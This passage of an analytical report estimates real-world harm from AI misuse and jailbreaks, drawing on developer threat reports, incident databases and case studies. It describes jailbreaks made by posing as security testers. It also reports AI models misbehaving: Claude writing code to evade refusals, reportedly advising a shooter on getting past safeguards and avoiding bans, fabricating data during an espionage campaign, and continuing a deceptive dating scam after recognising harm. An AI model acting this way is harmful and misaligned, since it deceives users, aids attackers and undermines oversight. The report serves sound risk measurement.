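A developer can better estimate the total number of accounts misusing its model by comparing two separate ways of finding them. Suppose that a classifier finds 200 such accounts, tips from outside investigators lead to 100, and 40 are on both lists. The classifier caught 40% of the accounts found through tips. If it also caught 40% of all the others, there were 500 in total, of which the company found 260. However, both methods are more likely to catch careless attackers, so the classifier's real share would be below 40%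 and the total above 500.

A company could also ask testers to imitate attackers and count how many it catches, which would show d for attackers who behave like the testers.

### What Anthropic's September 2026 report covers

Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation here means secretly using Claude's replies to train a rival model. This mainly harms Anthropic, although the company argues that the copied abilities could later help attackers.

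Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it found. It describes five biological cases and six involving conventional weapons, but these counts aren't evidence that the two kinds of misuse are about equally common, or that either is common. Cases selected this way are useful for learning what can happen, but they can't provide an average for any term in the harm formula.

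Only one of the cases, which involved distillation, used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic attributes this, at least for hacking, to the models' strong safeguards, which are probably part of the explanation. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months and could not use Mythos at all. Operations that use a new model also take time to find.

After the chikungunya platform, Anthropic describes four more biological cases. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models, about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers block this kind of work on stronger models and so forced the researcher onto the weaker ones. But it doesn't mention any blocked attempts on a stronger model in the case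 study, so the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for other reasons, such as price. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study planning.

The other three cases involved work that the classifiers let through:

- A customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its defences against the immune system.
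- A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop medicines such as painkillers, but some of the molecules could cause paralysis.
- A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

The classifiers worked as designed in these cases. Anthropic built them to keep novices from getting help with known weapons capable of mass casualties, but this was mostly new research by trained scientists that could lead to either medicines or poisons. Jailbreak success rates are irrelevant to such work because the researchers didn't need a jailbreak. In the harm formula, s is close to 1 for any request that the safeguards don't try to stop.

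It is also unclear whether these cases count as misuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, which is against the rules whatever the research topic. Adding all five cases to N as attempted biological attacks would mean assuming an intent that nobody has established.

The cases reveal more about what people do after a refusal, which the forum studies couldn't show. The chikungunya platform automatically sent sensitive requests to more permissive models, using code that Claude had largely written. The platform's developer had told Claude that the task was to deal with excessive refusals. For users of that platform, a better classifier on Claude reduces harm only to the extent that the other models are less capable than Claude.

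Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm.

This count is closer to a rate than the case studies are, because it covers a defined set of users over a defined period. But multiplying it by twelve to get 420 efforts a year would overcount, because research projects usually last longer than a month and the same ones would be counted repeatedly. The sweep could find only users whom Anthropic could connect to an institution, so it may have missed people using resellers or zero data retention services. It also doesn't cover people acting alone, who are the usual concern with novices and jailbreaks.

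Anthropic concludes that state-linked researchers want to use its models and get around its access controls to do so. It explicitly does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude. That seems right, because the chance that any of these projects would lead to an attack depends on governments' intentions, and chat logs contain little evidence about those.

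### Judging uplift by speed, scale and depth

For the hacking cases, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. It looks at the attacker's speed, the number of targets they reached, and depth, which seems to mean how far AI let them go into a target or a technical subject.

Speed, scale and depth correspond roughly to terms in the harm formula. Greater speed lets an attacker make more attempts in a year, which raises A. Scale can also raise A, or it can raise D if a single break-in exposes many organisations. Depth may raise P1 if it lets the attacker finish an attack that would otherwise have stalled, or D if it lets them reach more valuable data.

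The records contain only what happened with AI, which makes uplift hard to estimate. Anthropic reports, for example, that one group of criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. To call that uplift, an investigator has to judge how long the same people would have taken without Claude. Anthropic's investigators think that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. Their knowledge of hacking makes their opinion useful, but it is a much weaker comparison than the control group in a trial. It also doesn't account for the other models that the attackers could have used.

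Anthropic has reason to publish the attacks in which AI helped most, so the average uplift across all misuse is probably smaller than in these cases.

A large saving on one task can be a small saving overall, as with the cost of scam messages. In a hypothetical research project that takes 10,000 hours, a model that cuts the grant application from 100 hours to one shortens the project by about 1%.

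### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A June post, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026), summarises the results.

The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for hacking that year. Guru and colleagues chose them because the company knew enough about what each user had done to compare it with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations.

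Of these 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware, which is software for breaking into, damaging or spying on computers. Anthropic gives this as its main example of using AI to prepare for a cyberattack. The percentage covers only banned accounts with detailed records, so it may differ from the share among all accounts banned for hacking. It also does not measure what share of hackers use AI or what share of Claude users write malware.

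The way accounts were selected could greatly affect the share that had written malware. Suppose, using an invented total, that Anthropic banned 5,000 accounts for hacking that year. The study would then leave out all but 832 of them, and the share among all banned accounts could be anywhere from about 11%, if none of the omitted accounts had written malware, to about 95%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share could easily be well below 67%, because someone who spends weeks building malware leaves more to analyse than someone who asks three questions and gets banned. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so people writing software made up most of the sample.

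Far fewer accounts used AI in the later stages of an attack. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network. Dividing 54 by 560 doesn't give the share of malware writers who got into a network, because some may have done so without Claude's help, others may have sold their malware, and the 54 may include people who never wrote any.

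Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they were asking for, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues added the parts of the score instead of multiplying them so that someone who had built working malware would still score high even with no known victim. That makes sense for deciding whom to investigate. But as they acknowledge, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise from 33% to 56% is not a rise in expected harm. Their finding that lateral movement is the strongest marker of a high-risk account also needs some caution, because the scoring already gives extra weight to such techniques.

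### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft count

OpenAI mostly publishes reports on individual operations. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised American technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't state how many accounts it banned or reviewed, or how many similar operations it might have missed.

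OpenAI's report assesses the results of this activity, which many misuse reports can't do. OpenAI rated it Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. Category One is for operations that stay on one platform. OpenAI also found that most of the posts had attracted little or no visible response. An analyst who counted the posts as harm would have missed that almost nobody seemed to read them.

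A high rating for a campaign can overstate how much the model contributed to it. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America and rated the campaign Category Five, its first disruption at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they did use it to make fake leaked documents. But much of the published material seemed to be original work by local researchers who didn't know that Russians were running the project. The rating describes the whole campaign, and ChatGPT's contribution could have been a small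 part of it.

Google looks beyond its own model for evidence of misuse. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the company's research and the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for other organisations. The November edition covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Investigating a break-in can uncover the use of an open-weight model, which leaves no trace in any developer's logs. But Gemini accounts and Mandiant's clients are different populations, so a combined total would have no obvious denominator.

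Google has also reported that an attacker had a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that Google believes AI helped develop. It is the first such case Google knows of. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented this. The case is evidence of what attackers can now do with AI, but an estimate of realised harm should count it as zero unless someone identifies a victim.

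Microsoft's evidence comes largely from defending its customers. Its latest Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and compares that period with the year before. Security data on this scale includes a lot of activity that has nothing to do with language models. In an earlier edition, Microsoft said it had stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts in a year. That figure covers fraud by any method and measures prevented losses.

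The four companies' disclosures therefore can't simply be added up or ranked:

| Company | What it describes | Source of the evidence | Problem for a harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Selected operations and one large set of banned accounts | Use of Claude | The company chose the cases and accounts |
| OpenAI | Selected operations, often with their reach | Use of ChatGPT, and public posts | Reach includes work done without ChatGPT |
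| Google | Misuse of Gemini and other tools | Gemini, break-in investigations and research | The sources cover different populations |
| Microsoft | Attacks across its customers | Signals from its security systems | Much of the activity may not involve AI |

Adding the companies' totals would also count some attackers more than once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic found this pattern in a network of deceptive dating apps, which used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Three companies could each have banned the same people and reported them as a separate operation.

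### Whether outsiders can check these accounts

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own customers, and nobody else can read the logs. The companies also have something to gain, since a report about catching spies makes a company look vigilant and its models look powerful. In its report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese competitors of copying Claude and uses the biological cases to argue for restricting advanced biology features to approved users. A sceptic could fairly say that the public hears about the cases that suit the company.

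Whether outsiders can check a developer's records of misuse depends on the type of case. For hacking, Anthropic published some of the web addresses and the names of the malware that the attackers used, which security companies can look for in their own data. Anthropic also notes that Microsoft had already described one of the attackers' methods, an attack through hotel wifi, in July 2026. In an earlier case, OpenAI (2025) found that its banned accounts overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent scam emails.

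This kind of confirmation lets outsiders check that the attackers were real, but not how much uplift the model gave them, because that evidence is in the private conversations.

The biological cases are even harder to check. Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and many technical details, partly because naming the scientists could put them at risk. The decision is reasonable, but readers have to take the company's word for what the researchers were doing and how dangerous it was.

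Some of the admissions are more convincing because they make Anthropic look bad. The company reports that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude helped write software for avoiding its own refusals. It also reports that its safeguards stopped many, but not all, of the requests from a group in Yemen developing guided rockets. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these out, but including them doesn't make the selection of cases any more representative.

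An independent auditor could settle much of this without publishing anyone's conversations. The auditor would need a random sample of bans, to check whether the company had described them fairly, and a random sample of accounts the company had cleared. An auditor who saw only the published cases could confirm them but couldn't tell what was missing.

### More misuse or better detection

If the number of bans doubles, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

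Microsoft, for example, identified more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 (Zhou, 2025, in *Microsoft*). Some of that increase is probably real, since AI tools had become better and more popular. But we can't tell from the count alone how much of it came from more fakes being made and how much from more effort to find them.

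Better detection can also change the apparent mix of attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed to the rise in their risk scores, and a hypothetical example shows that it could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk users and 500 higher-risk users misuse a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 20% of each group, so 100 of the 300 accounts it catches, or 33%, are higher-risk. In the second half, it has better tools for finding serious attackers and catches 51% of the higher-risk users, or 255, while still catching 200 low-risk users. Higher-risk accounts now make up 56% of those caught, although the attackers haven't changed.

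Guru and colleagues have some evidence that this explanation is incomplete. They found more users asking for help with work inside networks, such as finding valid accounts, which fits a real change in behaviour. But a classifier that had become better at recognising those requests would produce the same pattern.

Bans can rise for other reasons too. Someone who opens a new account after every ban adds to the total each time, which may be why effective enforcement sometimes looks like a rise in misuse. A growing service will have more bans even if its users behave no worse. If bans rise by 50% while the number of users doubles, the rate per user has fallen by a quarter. Falling bans are just as ambiguous, because attackers may have moved to resellers or to open-weight models.

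A company could separate these effects by running its newest classifier over any old logs it still has. If the same classifier finds twice as much misuse in the second year as in the first, the increase can't be due to a better classifier, although attackers may have changed their wording in ways that make misuse easier or harder to spot. Repeating the test with imitation attackers every few months would show whether d was changing.

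Until companies publish results like these, an analyst can use the number of separate operations as a minimum for N and calculate totals for a range of detection rates. These totals would still cover only people using one developer's models, and any harm estimate based on them should show the whole range.

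## Tracing documented harm back to a model

Developers' records start with what people asked a model to do. An analyst can also start from a known theft, fraud or death and work backwards to the model. Four questions help with this:

- Did anyone suffer harm?
- Did the attacker use a model?
- Did the attacker need a jailbreak?
- Would the harm have happened anyway?

An incident counts fully towards harm from jailbreaks only if the answer to the first three questions is yes and the answer to the last, whether the harm would have happened without the model, is no. The last question rarely has a simple answer, because the attacker might have done some of the harm without the model. If a criminal attacked 17 organisations with a model's help and would have managed five without it (the five is an invented figure), the model added 12 victims.

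Some attackers use a jailbreak they don't need, because a plain request would have produced the same answer. Lying to a model about who is asking counts as a jailbreak here if the model would otherwise have refused.

These are the answers for ten cases, with the reasons below:

| Case | Harm | Model used? | Jailbreak needed? | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Data stolen, at least 17 organisations possibly affected; payments unknown | Yes | Probably | Partly |
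| State-linked spying, 2025 | A handful of break-ins | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Millions of records stolen; payments unknown | Yes | Unknown | Partly |
| Russian spying (GTG-20006), 2026 | Over 300,000 identity records and much else stolen | Yes | Unknown | Partly |
| Dating apps, 2026 | At least 25,000 people deceived; losses unknown | Yes | No | Partly |
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | Attacker dead, seven people injured | Yes | No sign of one | Probably |
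| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026 | Eight dead | Yes | Unknown, though reports describe one | Unknown |
| Massachusetts killings, 2026 | Two dead | Prosecutors say so | Unknown | Unknown |
| Boko Haram attacks | Deaths; the number due to AI is unknown | Former members say so | Sometimes used; need unknown | Unknown |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Sexualised images of real people, probably in the millions | Yes | No | Partly |

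Only one of the ten has a clear yes in the jailbreak column.

### Break-ins and stolen data

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The stolen data included patients' records, bank details and social security numbers.

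The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, with a few demanding more. The report doesn't say whether anyone paid. Multiplying 17 victims by $500,000 gives $8.5 million as a guess at the total demanded. The victims' losses could be much lower if nobody paid, or higher after the costs of lawyers, repairs and warning the people affected.

The criminal gave Claude a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude would probably have refused without it, although Anthropic doesn't say so. Anthropic thinks one person would have found the same attacks harder and slower to carry out by hand, which suggests that there would still have been some victims without the model, but fewer.

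The clearest case of attackers needing a jailbreak dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group had to convince Claude to take part, which it did by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

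MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes the campaign as carrying out operations, including data theft, "at approximately 30 entities". This wording makes it easy to confuse targets with victims, and counting all 30 as victims would overstate the number of victims several times over.

Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in this campaign, but the group was well resourced and relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so it could probably have spied on some of the same targets with human operators. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its results. The model's most likely effect was to let them pursue more targets at once.

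Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the largest thefts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identifiers. They also broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, at a software supplier, an attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations.

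Some of the group's other figures reflect access or boasts rather than damage. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic doesn't say that they copied all of them. At an energy company, they claimed to be able to control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. The only payments in the account are two rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 that one attacker claimed to have collected for reporting security flaws to companies he had broken into.

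The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. It also took email from at least eight organisations and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The worst consequences of such a theft may come months later on a battlefield, and nobody could confidently trace them to a chatbot.

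Both groups were probably capable of serious harm without AI. ShinyHunters was already selling stolen data in 2020. Anthropic says its evidence about GTG-20006 fits public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government blames for the 2020 SolarWinds break-ins. Given these histories, the groups would probably have carried out some of the thefts without Claude, but we can't tell from them how many of the 2026 victims the groups would have reached.

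The report doesn't say whether either group needed a jailbreak, but the ShinyHunters affiliates it describes stole other customers' access keys for Claude and used one for about three weeks. Identity checks do little to stop someone using a key stolen from a legitimate customer, and tests of jailbreak prompts don't measure this weakness.

### The dating-app network

Anthropic also describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users bought in-app coins to keep sending messages. The same feed included real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, who made video calls and reassured suspicious users.

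At least 25,000 people therefore talked to an AI on a service that had promised them real people. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them spent money, or how much. Using the average loss from reported romance scams to estimate their spending would be a mistake, because those victims have often lost far more than the price of some coins.

The studio didn't need a jailbreak. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, but carried on.

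A model that resisted every jailbreak in every published test could therefore have been used for the same work. Stopping this fraud would have required looking at the whole business, including who was paying whom and what the apps had promised their users.

Some of the fraud would have been possible without AI, since a company can pay people to write flirtatious messages. But Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or almost 170,000 a day. If a worker could write 500 a day (an invented figure), the studio would have needed about 340 workers. Most of the uplift probably came from the increased number of conversations, which is A in the harm formula.

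### Violence

Some of the most alarming reports document no harm. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on a test in which its investigators posed as members of the public. Four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, helped them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). The test is evidence about the safeguards, and so about s, but nobody was hurt, and a plan that looks workable to an investigator may be too difficult for the person asking to carry out.

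An arrest can also come before any harm. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* mentions a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege he may have used AI in the planning. A count of realised harm should exclude this case, though a study of attackers' intentions might include it.

On January 1, 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the explosives inside it went off. Seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

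The police did not describe a jailbreak. If OpenAI's account is right, he could have learned nearly as much from a search engine. He also had years of military training. The explosion probably would have happened anyway, though ChatGPT may have saved him some time.

**Tumbler Ridge.** Eight people died in a shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had blocked the shooter's account eight months earlier but had not told the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. ChatGPT reportedly also gave tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's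 *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting.

If these reports are accurate, the shooter got past safeguards. It is still unclear whether the chatbot's answers made the attack possible or more deadly. People carried out school shootings long before chatbots existed, and the necessary knowledge is not hard to find. The logs that OpenAI tried to keep secret may help settle this, but they can't show what the shooter would have done without the chatbot's answers.

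The missed chance to warn the police could matter more than the jailbreak, because banning an account does little to stop someone who already has a weapon and a plan. Attack success rates don't measure what a company does after it finds such a person.

CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that a teenager charged in Massachusetts with killing his mother and younger brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. Such a request may be a jailbreak attempt or a sincere request for fiction. Prosecutors may use such chats as evidence of what someone was thinking, but that would not show that the chatbot helped. The charges have not been proved.

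A chatbot can contribute to violence by encouraging a person who is already in distress, even if it supplies no useful information. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3, 2026, about the use of chatbots to plan gun violence. By then, AI chats had been linked to suicides in Florida and Texas as well as to the Canadian shooting. In the harm formula, encouragement would raise N, the number of people who act, but most jailbreak tests don't measure it. Someone who receives dozens of sympathetic replies over several weeks may never send a request that a grader would mark as harmful.

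The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that they told her both of the group's main factions used AI to get help with weapons, plan attacks and review missions afterwards. They named six commercial models or chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

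Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the leadership had set up dedicated teams with restricted access to the tools. Interviewees also described jailbreaks, misleading prompts and the use of several accounts. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the group began using AI years ago.

Former Boko Haram members' accounts are much better evidence of use than forum posts, because the members are describing their own organisation. The accounts are weaker evidence of uplift. Boko Haram had killed thousands of people before ChatGPT came out, and former members can't easily say which attacks would have failed without a chatbot. They might also exaggerate the group's sophistication or know only part of what it did. A researcher could compare similar units that did and didn't have access to the tools, but it would be wrong to blame a model for every death since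 the group adopted AI.

### Sexual images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes or nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the pictured person's own post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

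The group extrapolated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images. "Sexualised" is a broader category than "nude" or "illegal", and one person could appear in many images, so 3 million isn't a count of victims. Even so, the number of people affected is very unlikely to be small.

Most of these pictures did not require a jailbreak, because the tool's rules allowed them. X later said it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people in this way. Before then, an evaluation that counted only successes against a safeguard would have recorded few cases.

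Apps for making fake nude images were already available, so some of these pictures would have existed anyway. But people had to find such an app and often pay for it, whereas Grok was free and available right next to the photograph, which increased the number of images. Grok also posted the results publicly, where the victim could see them, which increased the damage per image (D).

Hotlines that receive reports of child sexual abuse material provide some of the few official-looking counts of AI-generated imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Video-generation tools improved greatly in that time, so much of the increase is probably real. But the count includes only videos that analysts found and recognised as AI-generated, and it usually doesn't show which model made them.

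In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of them came from Amazon, which had found child sexual abuse material while screening data for training its models. Most of the reports therefore describe old images that Amazon had collected from the internet, and very few describe images made by AI.

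### Harm that no jailbreak rate would have predicted

Governments have also used Claude to build surveillance tools, in cases less visible than the dating apps and the Grok images. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iranian security agencies. Claude refused their explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda. It did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software, which can look much like ordinary programming.

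A consultant who was probably working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude as the main engineer for a system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, the software left out a step that would have required a warrant. Anthropic closed the account, but the system runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban didn't affect it. Anthropic doesn't identify anyone harmed by the system. In principle, that could change years after Claude's work on it ended.

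In a third case, involving Chinese local security services, Claude first refused to write a report listing ten private citizens for the authorities to "control", then wrote it when the user asked again. Another user in the same operation got help across many sessions without any intervention. Measuring how often repeated requests succeed could have given some warning of the first failure, but the second wouldn't appear in a jailbreak rate.

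Total harm from misuse can be divided into two parts:

harm from misuse = harm that required a jailbreak + harm from requests the model would have answered anyway

Perfect resistance to jailbreaks would not prevent harm from requests that a model's safeguards don't cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a model adds $10 million of harm a year, of which $7 million comes from such requests. Perfect resistance would then prevent at most $3 million, and halving the jailbreak success rate might prevent $1.5 million. Changing the rules to cover more requests could prevent more, but part of the $7 million would remain under any realistic policy because developers can't prohibit all programming or roleplay.

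Jailbreak tests still have some use. The 2025 spying campaign depended on a jailbreak, and the proportion of such cases could rise as developers extend their safeguards to more kinds of request.

### What databases and police figures count

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, recorded 346 incidents in 2025, according to TechRound's report on an analysis by the news site Cybernews. Just over half (179) involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people. Another 37 involved violent or unsafe content, including some cases of self-harm, and Cybernews reportedly considered these the most severe.

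Incident counts are a poor measure of harm because one entry may describe a single fake video and another a fraud with 25,000 victims. The 346 incidents also include only those that somebody reported and an editor accepted, so they can't be used as a yearly total for N or A. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous victim, a new kind of attack or a court case than about a common type of scam. Coverage in English is probably better than in other languages.

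Many entries in the AI Incident Database don't identify which model was used. The database has a separate category for unknown developers of generative AI, which includes fake images and videos of the Air India crash of June 2025. Its *Unknown deepfake technology* page lists a case in which impersonators circulated fake explicit images of a Nashville meteorologist and asked for money. The case had a real victim, but because the tool is unknown, nobody can say whether its makers had built in any safeguards to break.

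Entries in the OECD's incident monitor can look more certain than they are. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) calls AI's role in a set of attacks "pivotal" and classes the deaths as realised harm. The entry is labelled "AI generated" and based on a news article. It categorises the news but adds no evidence about causation beyond what the article contained.

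For violence, the most cited figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of the internet. By July 2026, its tracker listed over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which the attackers used AI as an "operational assistant". These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

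"Linked to" is weaker than "caused by", but the difference tends to get lost when a claim is repeated. The headline of the Novinky.cz article translates as "AI helped with planning attacks. Over 70 dead confirmed". The article cites Tech Against Terrorism for both the cases and their link to AI, so it isn't a second source for the 70 deaths. None of the published totals separates out deaths that would have happened without AI.

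Cases like these will also become more common, regardless of uplift, because as more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have chat logs for police to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year commit serious violent attacks. If the share who asked a chatbot something relevant beforehand rises from 5% to 40%, the number of "AI-linked" attacks rises from 50 to 400, even if every one of them would have happened without AI. Researchers could correct for this by checking how often attackers used search engines for the same purpose, and whether total attacks had risen.

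Police statistics usually record the offence and the loss, but seldom the tool used. The FBI's online fraud figures cover every method. Most victims cannot tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them, and some who suspect AI will be wrong. Many victims of fraud and sexual abuse never go to the police, out of shame or because they expect no help.

So the databases probably miss most AI-assisted fraud, while the best-known violent cases may make AI's contribution look larger than it was. Adding the two kinds of figure together doesn't cancel these errors.

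### No known catastrophic attack

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI model helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack with a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years is a short time in which to observe a rare event, so the lack of a known case does not show that the risk is very low.

Suppose that such attacks happen at random at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

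chance of no attacks = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a record of zero, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

With T equal to four years, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 attacks a year, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of four years without an attack would be less than 5%.

The figure of 0.75 is not a forecast, because zero attacks in four years is also what one would expect if the rate were one in a thousand years. The record does little to distinguish between low rates. The chance of four years without an attack is 82% if attacks average one every 20 years, and 96% if they average one a century. Other evidence is needed to narrow the range, such as how rare these attacks were before AI and the results of uplift trials.

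The count of zero depends on a definition of the event that leaves out guns and conventional explosives. If the definition included any mass killing in which the attacker reportedly got planning help from a chatbot, Tumbler Ridge would probably count. One event in four years would raise the upper limit to about 1.2 a year, and including the Tech Against Terrorism cases would raise it further. If the definition required proof that the model made the difference, the count might return to zero, but only because nobody has been able to prove whether it did. An analyst should fix the definition before counting.

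**The constant rate.** The other weak point is the assumption that the rate hasn't changed. Models in 2022 could do far less than they can now. If the rate had doubled every year, most of the risk would fall in the latest year. Writing r for that year's rate, the expected number of attacks over the four years is

r × (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.875r

Setting this equal to 3 gives an upper limit of 1.6 attacks a year for the latest year, more than twice the earlier figure. If models became capable enough to matter only six months ago, the relevant T is half a year and the limit is six a year. Nobody seriously expects six such attacks a year, but the calculation shows how little a period without attacks can rule out when the technology keeps changing.

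The rate could change suddenly. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could give people who already want to use a biological weapon the skill they lack. If that is right, the number of capable attackers could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly once models, and any jailbreaks for them, became good enough. Four years of weaker models would have given almost no warning of that rise. The laboratory trials described earlier suggest that mid-2025 models had not reached that point for novices, but they don't cover the models of late 2026.

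The record also contains only known attacks. Investigators might never learn that an attacker used an open-weight model if the attacker later destroyed the computer it ran on. This matters less for attacks with many deaths, which get intensive investigations, than for failed attempts that nobody notices.

### What a first case might look like

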